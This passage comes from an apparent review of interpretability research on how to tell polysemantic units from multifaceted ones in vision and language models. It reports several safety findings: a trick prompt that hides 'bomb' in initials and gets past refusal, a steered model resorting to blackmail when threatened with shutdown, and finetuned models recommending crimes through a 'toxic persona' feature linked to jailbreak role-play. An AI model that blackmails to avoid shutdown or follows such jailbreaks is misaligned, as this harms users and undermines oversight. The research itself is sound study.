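Dreyer and colleagues also describe a neuron that fires on toy windmills and on dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. They regard these as the same feature, although CLIP places the windmills far from the dogs, and note that contributions can be similar for abstract features even when CLIP distances are large. Scoring by CLIP distance would therefore penalize a method that correctly grouped the windmills and ears together.

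In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) added a rule for deciding which units to split. Their units are channels, each of which applies one detector across a whole image. A channel is a candidate if it matters to at least two of ImageNet's classes. For each of these classes, they average the previous layer's contributions to the channel, and they call the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the averages is below 0.5. One channel responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine similarity of 0.47.

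The cutoff was chosen by hand. Nearly all the pairs of classes below it that shared a channel were far apart in WordNet, so the rule is unlikely to split a channel shared by several breeds of dog. But WordNet records how word meanings are related, not how things look, so the rule could still split a channel for triangular shapes. The clocks and cauliflowers are also just below the cutoff.

To split a channel, Hesse and colleagues make two copies of it and remove from each the connections that mainly serve the other class. The connections that serve neither class in particular now count twice, so a third channel subtracts them once. The three together reproduce the original activation. On new images, the average activations as a share of the original were:

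| Images shown | Channel for the first class | Channel for the second class | Correcting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The split works because each new channel responds to one class and hardly at all to the other. But it would work on any unit whose contexts have separate sources, so its success is not evidence that the classes are unrelated.

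*DUNE* (2026) needs no class labels and uses a clustering algorithm to set the number of groups. It divides each of the unit's incoming weights among new subunits so that their outputs add up exactly to the original unit's output. The main test used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The similarity score for each unit's top images rose from 36 to 65 out of 100. A second score, for how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all images, rose from 10 to 34. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent. Dividing the weights at random gave much worse results, so the groups reflect real structure in the contributions.

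In one configuration, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 units, but a split doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic. The similarity score would also rise if the method divided a dog-head unit into left-facing and right-facing heads, because dogs that face the same way look more alike. Later layers still receive only the sum of the subunits, so the division describes how the unit is activated, not its output.

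### When a split divides one feature

PURE, like DUNE, would probably split a unit that combines several cases of one feature, such as the dog-head unit. The rule of Hesse and colleagues is less likely to make this mistake with the dog-head unit, because photographs of each breed show dogs facing both ways, so the averages for two breeds would be similar. The rule would fail where the cases coincide with classes. For example, a vehicle unit that took its input from separate bus and bicycle detectors would count as polysemantic.

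Golimblevskaia and colleagues report what looks like a real example in a language model. Their method, CircuitLens, takes 100 inputs that activate a latent and lists the earlier latents and attention heads that contributed most to each activation. It then groups the inputs by how much these lists overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, it found an average of 1.05 groups per latent in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The team interprets the layer 7 figure as clear polysemanticity. However, the number of groups also depends on how much of the network comes before a latent, and almost nothing comes before the latents in the first layer.

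One latent in layer 12 fires on words with no obvious common theme, and the method sorts its inputs into several groups. Golimblevskaia and colleagues then traced which earlier words contributed to its activation through the attention heads. In every group, the latent fired on something the text had already mentioned or had marked with a word like "the", "this", "former" or "latter". All the groups seem to express one feature, roughly a reference to something the reader can already identify. The model may detect the different cues separately.

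CircuitLens allows for this by having a language model describe each group and then combine the descriptions into one. That suits the latent in layer 12, but the method combines the descriptions for every latent, including any that really are polysemantic. The combined description needs testing on new inputs, like any other description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping picks up sub-circuits as well as main circuits, and that its settings need tuning to avoid dividing latents too finely.

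### Many harms and one kind of request

Unioning over cases may also help explain how a language model recognises requests that it should refuse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They started from a latent that fires on many kinds of harmful request and traced its strongest links backwards, using weights corrected for how often latents fire together. The links often led to latents for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems, which fire mostly on text like that used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. General latents like the one they started from fire mostly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful.

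Backdoors and explosives have little in common as topics, but the model should refuse to help with either. A general latent that responds to both therefore looks more like the dog-head unit than like a neuron for dogs and cars. An investigator who looked only at the latent's sources might miss this shared use and call it polysemantic.

An experiment with a trick prompt supports the link between particular and general latents. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. The model wrote out the word and began to answer before it refused. Latents for bombs were active as soon as the word appeared, but latents for harmful requests were weak or inactive. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a latent for *making* a bomb at that point, the harmful-request latents became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating latents for bombs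 in general raised the chance of a refusal to at most 6 per cent. The general latents apparently depend on certain specific routes, and can stay inactive in a case that fits their description when none of those routes is active. The intervention was strong, though, at ten times the latent's normal level.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that finetuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant, connects them. Their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few latents for refusal. This evidence is weak because a dictionary mainly learns latents for activity that its training text produces, and ordinary text contains few refusals by an assistant. A more direct test would trace the same links in the model before and after finetuning.

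The different harms also don't all converge at a single point in the model. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's responses to 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen latents that were consistently influential when it refused. These latents were strongly connected to one another, but their output directions fell loosely into several groups with different meanings. If refusal depended on one direction, the latents should all push the model's activity in roughly the same way. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear yes-or-no classifier. They cite other work that describes refusal as a cone, a range of directions that can be combined in different proportions. The model may therefore have several partly overlapping unions, each covering some of the harms, and one latent labelled "harmful request" need not cover them all.

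## Testing whether the unit does the same work in every situation

The effects of a unit's activity are better evidence of a shared feature than the causes of that activity. To test for a shared feature, an investigator uses a proposed description of the unit to predict how changing its activity would change the output in each activation context, then makes the change and checks the predictions. The unit is probably multifaceted if one description gives correct predictions across contexts, and probably polysemantic if each context needs its own description.

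To test whether the unit does the same work in every context, the investigator has to look at the network's output, or at later units with a well-established role. Reading the unit's outgoing weights isn't enough, because they are the same in every context and so every polysemantic unit would pass.

A correct prediction in one context doesn't show that a unit does the same work in others. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". When they suppressed a group of latents related to Jordan, the model's score for "basketball" changed a great deal, as expected from the group's label. But one latent in that group fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, which a test on this prompt alone would not reveal.

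### Changing a latent's activity

Researchers using a cross-layer transcoder multiply a latent's activation by a chosen factor and pass the altered signal on to the model. A factor of 0 removes the latent's contribution, and a factor of −1 reverses it. Ameisen and colleagues often use −1, which gives the latent a value it never takes in normal use. The model may respond differently to this signal against the feature than it would to no signal at all. As in tracing, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so the experiment misses any effect the latent has on those patterns.

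Tracing can suggest which interventions to try, but it can't replace them because it predicts their effects imperfectly. In one set of tests, the traced influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent.

A single striking result can mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly outputs 95 for 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, the output became 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the output was 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

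### An addition latent outside arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. It fires on sums like 36 + 59, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it also fires on journal citations, astronomical records and tables that contain no explicit sum. In each of these texts, the model has to write a number that it could get by such an addition.

| Text | What the model has to fill in | Possible sum |
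|---|---|---|
| A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year of publication | 1959 + 36 = 1995 |
| A record of periods lasting 38 to 39 minutes, the latest starting at minute 6 | The minute at which it ends | 6 + 39 = 45 |
| A table with a monthly cost of $26,880, rising by about $9,000 a month | The next month's cost | 26 + 9 = 35 (thousands) |

The year in the citation follows from the volume number, because a journal's volume number usually rises by one each year. *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. Given "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", the model has to continue with "995".

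The astronomical record fits the description well on a closer look. The three periods before the last one lasted 38.45, 38.59 and 38.74 minutes. The next period starts at 6.45. If the trend continues, it will last about 38.9 minutes and end at about 45.3.

The table is a less clear example. Lindsey and colleagues describe its costs as rising by $8,970 a month, but the last two steps are $8,940. This makes no difference to the latent, because both steps are close to $9,000 and both lead to a cost between $35,000 and $36,000. A bigger problem is that the model could predict a cost beginning with 35 without adding. Each cost is roughly 30 per cent of the revenue in the same row, and 30 per cent of $119,600 is $35,880. The latent's activity suggests that the model is adding, but does not show that its answer depends on the sum.

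Lindsey and colleagues tested the citation by intervention. Tracing had shown that the model combines several latents it also uses for plain sums with latents for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. They first suppressed the latent for 6 plus 9, using a factor of −2. They then reversed that latent and activated the latent for adding two numbers that both end in 9.

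| Intervention | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Suppress "6 plus 9" | 22.2% | below 2% | 54.8% | 8.5% |
| Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" | 2.2% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 66.6% |

After the latent was suppressed, the model still chose a year in the 1990s but lost the correct final digit. That makes sense if this latent supplies the digit and others supply the approximate size of the sum. The latent had only a weak direct effect on the output, and most of its influence passed through later latents for sums ending in 95 and for writing "995". An investigator who measured only the direct effect might have concluded that the latent hardly matters in citations.

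The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression, which might have changed the answer even if the latent had merely supported 1995 as a familiar year for this journal. If the latent instead represents addition, the swap should produce one specific year, 1998, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. It did, although 1995 kept a probability of 18.2 per cent, which suggests that the swap did not remove all the support for the original digit.

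The latent might instead represent "the next number ends in 5", however the model arrives at that number. Lindsey and colleagues can rule this out for plain sums, because they ran all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and saw that the latent responds to particular pairs of final digits. For citations, one could test volume 37 of a journal that started in 1959. The year is again 1995, but it comes from 7 plus 8, so a latent for adding 6 and 9 should not activate.

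It would also help to repeat the swap on many citations and report how often it works, which would show how often the description holds. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with rhyming poems, where the model activates latents for a possible final word before it writes the line. When they activated a latent for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. However, activating a latent where it was inactive shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does when it activates by itself.

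The evidence that plain sums and citations share a feature is therefore quite strong, even though the swap covered only one citation. For the astronomical record and the table, the evidence comes only from the inputs.

### The same work can lead to different outputs

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. A latent for 4 plus 5 is active, as it is in the plain sum, but here 9 would be the wrong answer. Tracing by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that the model handles this as follows:

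1. Some latents detect an expression in which a sum will be multiplied by something else. They help activate both the latent for 4 plus 5 and a latent for 3 times 9.
2. The latent for 4 plus 5 raises the score for writing "9". It also feeds latents that use 9 as an input to a further calculation.
3. The latent for 3 times 9 raises the score for "27".
4. Another latent marks 9 as an intermediate result and slightly lowers the score for "9".

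The last step probably doesn't explain why the model avoids answering 9. The strongest inhibition of "9" comes from the dictionary's error terms.

A latent can do the same work in two contexts without producing the same output. This one contributes to 9 in one context and to 27 in the other, but the description "the sum of 4 and 5" covers both. If that description is right, replacing the latent with one for 4 plus 4 should lower the answer to the plain sum from 9 to 8 and the answer to the longer expression from 27 to 24.

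This suggests a better standard. A unit does the same work in two contexts if a single description of it, together with what each context requires, predicts the effect of changing the unit in both. InceptionV1's mixed dog-and-car neurons fail it. Suppressing such a neuron should weaken the evidence for a dog in one picture and for a car in another, and predicting both effects requires describing the neuron as a detector of dogs or cars.

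The standard also makes it easier to cheat, because once outputs may differ, an investigator can explain almost any result as the same feature used in a new way. As with new inputs, the remedy is to write down the prediction before seeing the result. This is easiest in arithmetic, where the expected output is a particular number.

Words also have several properties, and which one matters depends on the context. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three feed the same later latents. Only the letter D matters here, and suppressing the three latents weakens later latents for writing "DA". In a sentence about cameras, the word's meaning would matter more. If such a latent affected spelling in one text and subject matter in another,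 it could still represent one feature, because a single word has both a spelling and a meaning.

### Latents that fire without affecting the answer

Suppressing an active latent sometimes leaves the model's answer unchanged. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents, A and B, that are active when a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?" Both fire on the word "green" and in texts about it, and the examples that activate them most strongly look alike. Both also directly raise the scores of words related to green, and they sit in similar layers. When the researchers suppressed B, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red", but it stayed the same when they suppressed A.

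The later latents that latent A feeds deal with the codes that web pages use for colours, in which green is 00FF00. Latent B feeds latents for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one for writing the word "green". This difference suggests that the earlier test did not need latent A, rather than that latent A does nothing or that other latents make up for its loss. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed latent A again. This time the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

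Latent A apparently represents green as a numerical code, so the description "green" is too broad. A null result counts against a description only if the description predicts an effect in that context. The null result for the question about grass therefore counts against "green" but not against "green as a colour code", which predicts no effect there.

The researchers used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) to find the later latents. Ameisen and colleagues had used this correction for interference to trace a latent's sources, and the researchers applied it in the forward direction. TWERA multiplies the fixed weight between two latents by the earlier latent's average activation, weighting each token by how strongly the later latent fires on it. Suppose a latent for green has a weight of 0.3 to a latent for colour codes and 0.9 to a latent for golf. If its weighted average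 activation is 2 where the colour-code latent fires and 0.01 where the golf latent fires, the scores are 0.6 and 0.009. The golf latent scores lower despite its larger weight because the green and golf latents almost never fire together.

TWERA leaves out effects that pass through attention, and it handles inhibition poorly. If one latent completely suppresses another, the two never fire together, so the score is zero however important the connection is. The weighting also favours rare targets. A later latent that fires only alongside the earlier one can score highly even if it is inactive in most of the contexts where the earlier one fires. As with sources, comparing contexts requires a separate ranking for each one.

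Another example from Anthropic shows how checking which later latents a latent feeds can correct its description. Three latents active on "What is the color of a sapphire?" all appear to be about blue. One feeds latents that are not specifically about blue, so it probably represents colour in general. Another feeds latents for the red, green and blue channels of a digital colour, and its examples concern the three channels as a group. The third feeds latents for naming the colour blue, and it is the only one that changes the answer when suppressed, from "blue" to "red".

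To see whether this works more generally, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five latents. The latents in a group looked alike, but suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, to rank each group from the most to the least likely to have this effect. They repeated the task with the latents in different orders, so that the correct one appeared in every position equally often. The score is

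(rank of the correct latent − 1) / (number of latents in the group − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later latents ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

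The strongest examples alone were barely better than guessing. Adding the later latents helped more than adding the promoted words, but the gain was modest. In a group of four, the correct latent's average rank would improve from about 2.4 to about 2.1 when the model had all the information.

Ten groups is also a small sample. If the model had ranked each group arbitrarily but consistently, the average would typically fall within about 0.12 of 0.5, so even 0.355 could partly reflect luck. The comparison between the rows is probably more reliable, since all four use the same groups. The result still covers only latents that the researchers selected because they were hard to tell apart, and it measures an effect on only one prompt per group. It supports looking at later latents before choosing an intervention, but not as a substitute for intervening.

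### Reading about a behaviour and producing it

Some latents fire on text that describes a behaviour. If such a latent also makes the model behave that way, reading about the behaviour and producing it may be two facets of one feature. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests why a model might have such latents. Training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, so they may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

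Anthropic's May 2026 updates describe a test of several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it has an opportunity for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. When the researchers raised the activity of the desperation latents one at a time, only one made the model resort to blackmail.

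The effective latent and one of the ineffective ones have similar strongest examples and promote similar words, but the ineffective one feeds later latents for describing a willingness to act, while the effective one feeds later latents for acting on it. In this case, the examples that activate a latent don't show whether it concerns desperation as a topic or as a driver of behaviour. The update doesn't report how often the blackmail occurred, so it is hard to judge how reliable the effect is.

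Researchers at OpenAI have studied a similar question in more detail. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated why training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave badly in general. For example, they trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. To find latents that might be responsible, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

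1. They measured the average activation of each latent on 44 test prompts before and after the training, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these by adding the latent's direction to the activations at every token. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, meaning answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts.
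3. For each of the 40, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. They then kept the ten latents with the largest effect.

The most effective one, latent 10, responds most strongly in ordinary web text to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a German wartime pilot boasting about his attacks. In chats, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by telling it to play an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues used its peak activation to pick out these role-playing prompts. The activation is higher for a random role-playing prompt than for a random harmless prompt 96 per cent of the time, and higher than for a random prompt that tries to get around restrictions in another way 93 per cent of the time.

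OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it the "toxic persona" latent, and the interventions broadly fit that description. Raising its activity made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character. Lowering it in models that had learned to misbehave reduced the misbehaviour, but by different amounts. It almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code, but not that of a model trained on bad legal information. Steering strong enough to cause misbehaviour also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

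Raising the activity of latent 10 led the original model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, although the training data had consisted largely of errors. Raising a latent for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Raising latent 10 also made the original model better at predicting the answers in every dataset of incorrect advice, and worse at predicting those in almost every dataset of correct advice. The improvement on incorrect advice helps explain how the training could have increased the latent's activity.

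Latent 10 can be active without visible misbehaviour. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent is also not a general detector of misaligned answers, because some models trained on text written by people gave slightly misaligned answers while it was not very active. Wang and colleagues think these answers have a different cause, connected with a loss of coherence.

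Similar latents may exist in other models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports latents in Llama and Qwen models that become more active after this kind of training.

It is less certain that latent 10 does the same work when the model reads a quotation as when it answers a user. Steering the latent changed how the model answers users, but for quotations the only evidence is that the latent fires. A direct test would be to suppress the latent while the model reads a story with a villain. If the latent represents this kind of character, the model should get worse at predicting the villain's next words but hardly change in its predictions for the narrator.

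The direction of an intervention also matters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents whose activity had fallen after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest fall is most active on instructional text on the web and, in chats, on the marker that opens each assistant message. A helpful explanation is likely to follow in both contexts, though they look quite different. Raising this latent brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1 per cent of answers incoherent.

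Lowering the assistant latent in the original model did not have the opposite effect. OpenAI describes the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", and the answers after raising it as clear, neutral and practical. Several other latents linked to helpful answers were also much better at reducing misalignment than at causing it, while the misaligned persona latents worked in both directions. The effect of lowering the assistant latent suggests that it represents a style of giving advice. Someone who had only raised it might have described it as a switch between good and bad behaviour.

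The method of Wang and colleagues starts with the latents whose activity changes most, and these need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. The model's loss on an answer is low when it finds the answer likely. If **a** is the current activation, **ā** the average activation, **d** the latent's direction and **g** the gradient of the loss, then resetting the activity along **d** to its average changes the loss by approximately

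−(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

If **g** · **d** is −0.2 and the activity along **d** is 3 above average, the estimate is 0.6, which means the answer would become less likely without the latent's contribution. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on two million latents, but it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant, so the most promising latents still need a steering test.

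Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They used 35 pairs from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both comparisons. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than steering with any other latent they tested for either behaviour.

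This latent's strongest examples in web text are long political arguments, but steering with it makes the model write violent or extreme rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. The label fits both findings, but they chose it after seeing them. It can be tested on new texts, such as a furious hotel review and a calm analysis of tax policy. If "provocative" is right, the latent should fire on the review and stay mostly inactive on the analysis. If the reverse happens, "political argument" describes the inputs better, and the steering effect needs another explanation.

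## Judging units that fire across languages, drawings and images

If a unit fires on both a French sentence and its Chinese translation, or on both a photograph and a written name, it can't be tracking one string of letters. Such contexts rule out the most obvious surface cue without the word-form controls that a single language needs. Other cues remain, since English and French texts share names, digits and many spellings. Investigators therefore still have to test the unit on new inputs and check what makes it fire and what its firing affects.

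### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

The best-known early examples come from human brains. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from electrodes implanted in eight patients to locate the source of their epilepsy. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrodes couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight responded to a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not for pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. Because the team could show only about 90 pictures in a session, finding one that drives a cell suggests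 that the cell has other triggers too, so they did not conclude that each cell represents one thing. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that a cell known for responding to Jennifer Aniston also fired for her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found that 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the written name of what it showed.

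*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar neurons in CLIP's image network. One fires on photographs of spiders, on Spider-Man in costume or in comics, and on pictures of the word "spider". Many of these neurons also respond to things well outside the named concept. A neuron for Donald Trump fires on his campaign hats and, more weakly, on Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and a neuron for Hitler responds to German food. The team labelled about 650 images by hand to see how the Trump neuron's response varied. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, so the name fits the strongest activations best. Goh and colleagues worry that the term "concept neurons" encourages people to read too much into these units. They compare them instead to topics, which group things that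 tend to appear together. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic.

A neuron's effect on the model's output also provides some evidence. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that fires on piggy banks and on the string "$$$". Activating it with such text can make the model classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank, so the text pushes the output the same way a picture of a piggy bank would. This is weaker evidence than an intervention on the neuron alone, because the text will activate other neurons too. Such an intervention requires carefully chosen images, because a neuron may have little effect on most of them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) measured how each neuron affects the output through later attention heads, and found a significant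 effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In language models, researchers can change the units as well as record from them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that ask for the opposite of "small". Their tracing suggests the following account:

1. Latents for small size and for antonyms become active, and they are largely the same ones in each language.
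2. The antonym latents change which earlier tokens the model attends to. This helps activate latents for saying something that means "large".
3. Other latents detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and help select the right word in that language.

The second step is the least certain, because tracing can't show changes in attention.

The researchers grouped 27 latents as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified graph for every prompt. A latent can be active without mattering to the answer, as the colour-code latent was in the question about grass, so 10 is the better guide to how many latents contribute to the answer on all three prompts.

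Three interventions tested whether the parts of this account are independent of one another.

| Part changed | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | Suppress the antonym latents and activate synonym latents | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| The word | Replace latents for small size with latents for heat | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
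| The language | Replace latents that detect one language with those for another | The answer in the new language |

The synonym and heat latents came from English prompts, so the French and Chinese results test them in contexts that played no part in their selection. This is good evidence that the latents play the same role across languages. But the synonym latents had to be six times as active as in their original prompt. The change took effect at about four times the original level in all three languages. The researchers also changed whole groups of latents together, so the results support a shared feature for the group but don't show that each latent would pass the test alone.

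Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but English is the default output. The latents for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on their translations, so an investigator who looked only at direct effects might have mistaken them for English latents. Output in the other languages relies more on latents for saying a particular word in a particular language. The latents that detect an English quotation mark promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing other latents that would suppress it.

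To see how common shared latents are, the researchers ran the model on paragraphs and their translations, and recorded which latents were active anywhere in each text. They then divided the number active in both texts by the number active in at least one. If 300 latents are active on the English text, 300 on the French and 200 on both, the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more latents across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

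Anthropic later noticed that the overlap between English and French grows with the length of the text. Stray activations or latents that track position could cause this, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more, even though their average length was no greater. In unrelated texts, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, fit the idea that the representation becomes richer and more specific. They also imply that testing a latent on isolated short sentences may underestimate how broadly it responds across languages.

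*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own non-Latin script activates a largely different set of latents. The finding concerns latents associated with particular languages, so it doesn't contradict the results for "small". It does suggest testing such latents on text in Latin letters, since a latent labelled "Hindi" might respond only to the Devanagari script.

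### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied categories such as number, gender and tense. They used two models with eight billion parameters: Llama 3, whose training text was more than 90 per cent English, and Aya 23, whose developers designed it for 23 languages. The procedure had four steps:

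1. Take sentences in those 23 languages from a collection in which linguists have labelled the grammar of every word.
2. For each category and language, train a simple classifier to detect the category from the activations in the model's middle layer.
3. Train an SAE on the same layer, and estimate how much each latent influences each classifier.
4. Keep the 32 most influential latents for each classifier, and compare the lists across languages.

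The overlap reached 50 per cent for some categories, which for two lists of 32 would mean about 21 latents in common. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different categories overlapped by only 13.9 per cent on average. Some pairs shared more, such as masculine gender and singular number at 40.6 per cent, which makes sense because languages often mark both with a single ending or pronoun.

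The team then ablated latents and tested the classifiers again. They counted a latent as multilingual if it was influential in at least two languages, a loose criterion that even a latent shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet. Removing all the multilingual latents reduced the classifiers' average performance on Llama 3 to 61 per cent, and removing only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64 per cent, so the result hardly depended on latents that barely met the criterion.

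These classifiers are not part of the language model, however, so their dependence on a latent shows that the latent carries the information, but not that the model uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this more directly by changing one latent at a time while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, and checking whether the translation changed from, say, present to past tense. Changing a single latent was often enough, though not for every category, and other grammatical categories seldom changed with it. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the intervention for particular categories and languages, and strong interventions sometimes produced nonsense. Some latents that mattered greatly to a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote.

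Grammatical gender can be used to test what these latents have in common. The word for "moon" is feminine in French and masculine in German, and the word for "sun" is the reverse. A latent for feminine gender should fire on "la lune" and "die Sonne" but not on "der Mond" or "le soleil". A latent that fired on both words for "moon" would be tracking something about the moon, or what people associate with it, rather than grammatical gender.

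### Eyes in characters and in code

Anthropic's October 2025 updates describe latents that respond to drawings as well as prose. Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar had Claude draw smiley faces in two text formats, ASCII art and SVG. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG is code that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. They removed any comments that named parts of the face. A latent in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku fired on the eyes in both drawings and on descriptions of eyes in several languages.

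The eyes were "@" signs in the ASCII face and small circles in the SVG face, so the researchers tested whether these symbols were enough:

| Input | Does the "eye" latent fire? |
|---|---|
| An "@" alone | No |
| Two "@" signs below an underscore and slashes that form the top of a head | Yes |
| Small circles after a larger circle for the face | Yes |
| The same eyes moved above the rest of the face | No |

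The first two rows rule out "@" as the description. The last row doesn't rule out "eye", because the model reads the text in order, and when the eyes come first, nothing has yet suggested a face. Similarly, in a person's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose latent fired until the researchers moved the nose code below the eye code. These latents therefore seem to represent what a shape probably is given the text so far, which can differ from what it is in the finished drawing.

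The latents also sometimes activate on the wrong things. The dog's ears and nose activated an "eye" latent to some extent, and in one version a collar activated a "mouth" latent. It's also unclear how much superficial details matter. The update reports that the colour of the circles affects the "eye" latent in Haiku, but also that such latents are fairly resistant to changes in colour and size, and it gives no counts that would settle this.

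The researchers found latents for smiles, cats and other things by running plain sentences through a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test the latents' effects, they gave the model the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar drawing. Lowering a latent for saying "smile" turned the smile into a frown in both SVG and ASCII, and a weaker intervention produced a straight mouth. Raising a latent for saying "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Latents found in prose therefore changed drawings in ways that matched their labels.

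This evidence does not apply directly to the "eye" latent. The latents that worked best for steering raise the probability of particular words, such as "smile", whereas the "eye" latent recognises something already in the text. The "smile" latent also fires in the ASCII face, just before the mouth, so there is evidence for it from both activations and steering. Nobody has reported both for the "eye" latent in Haiku.

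Tarng and colleagues had also not yet studied how these latents become active. An eye in prose and an eye in SVG code consist of entirely different tokens, so the model may well detect them separately and then combine them, as InceptionV1 does with dogs facing left and right. The update presents its results as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### Latents that serve only images or only text

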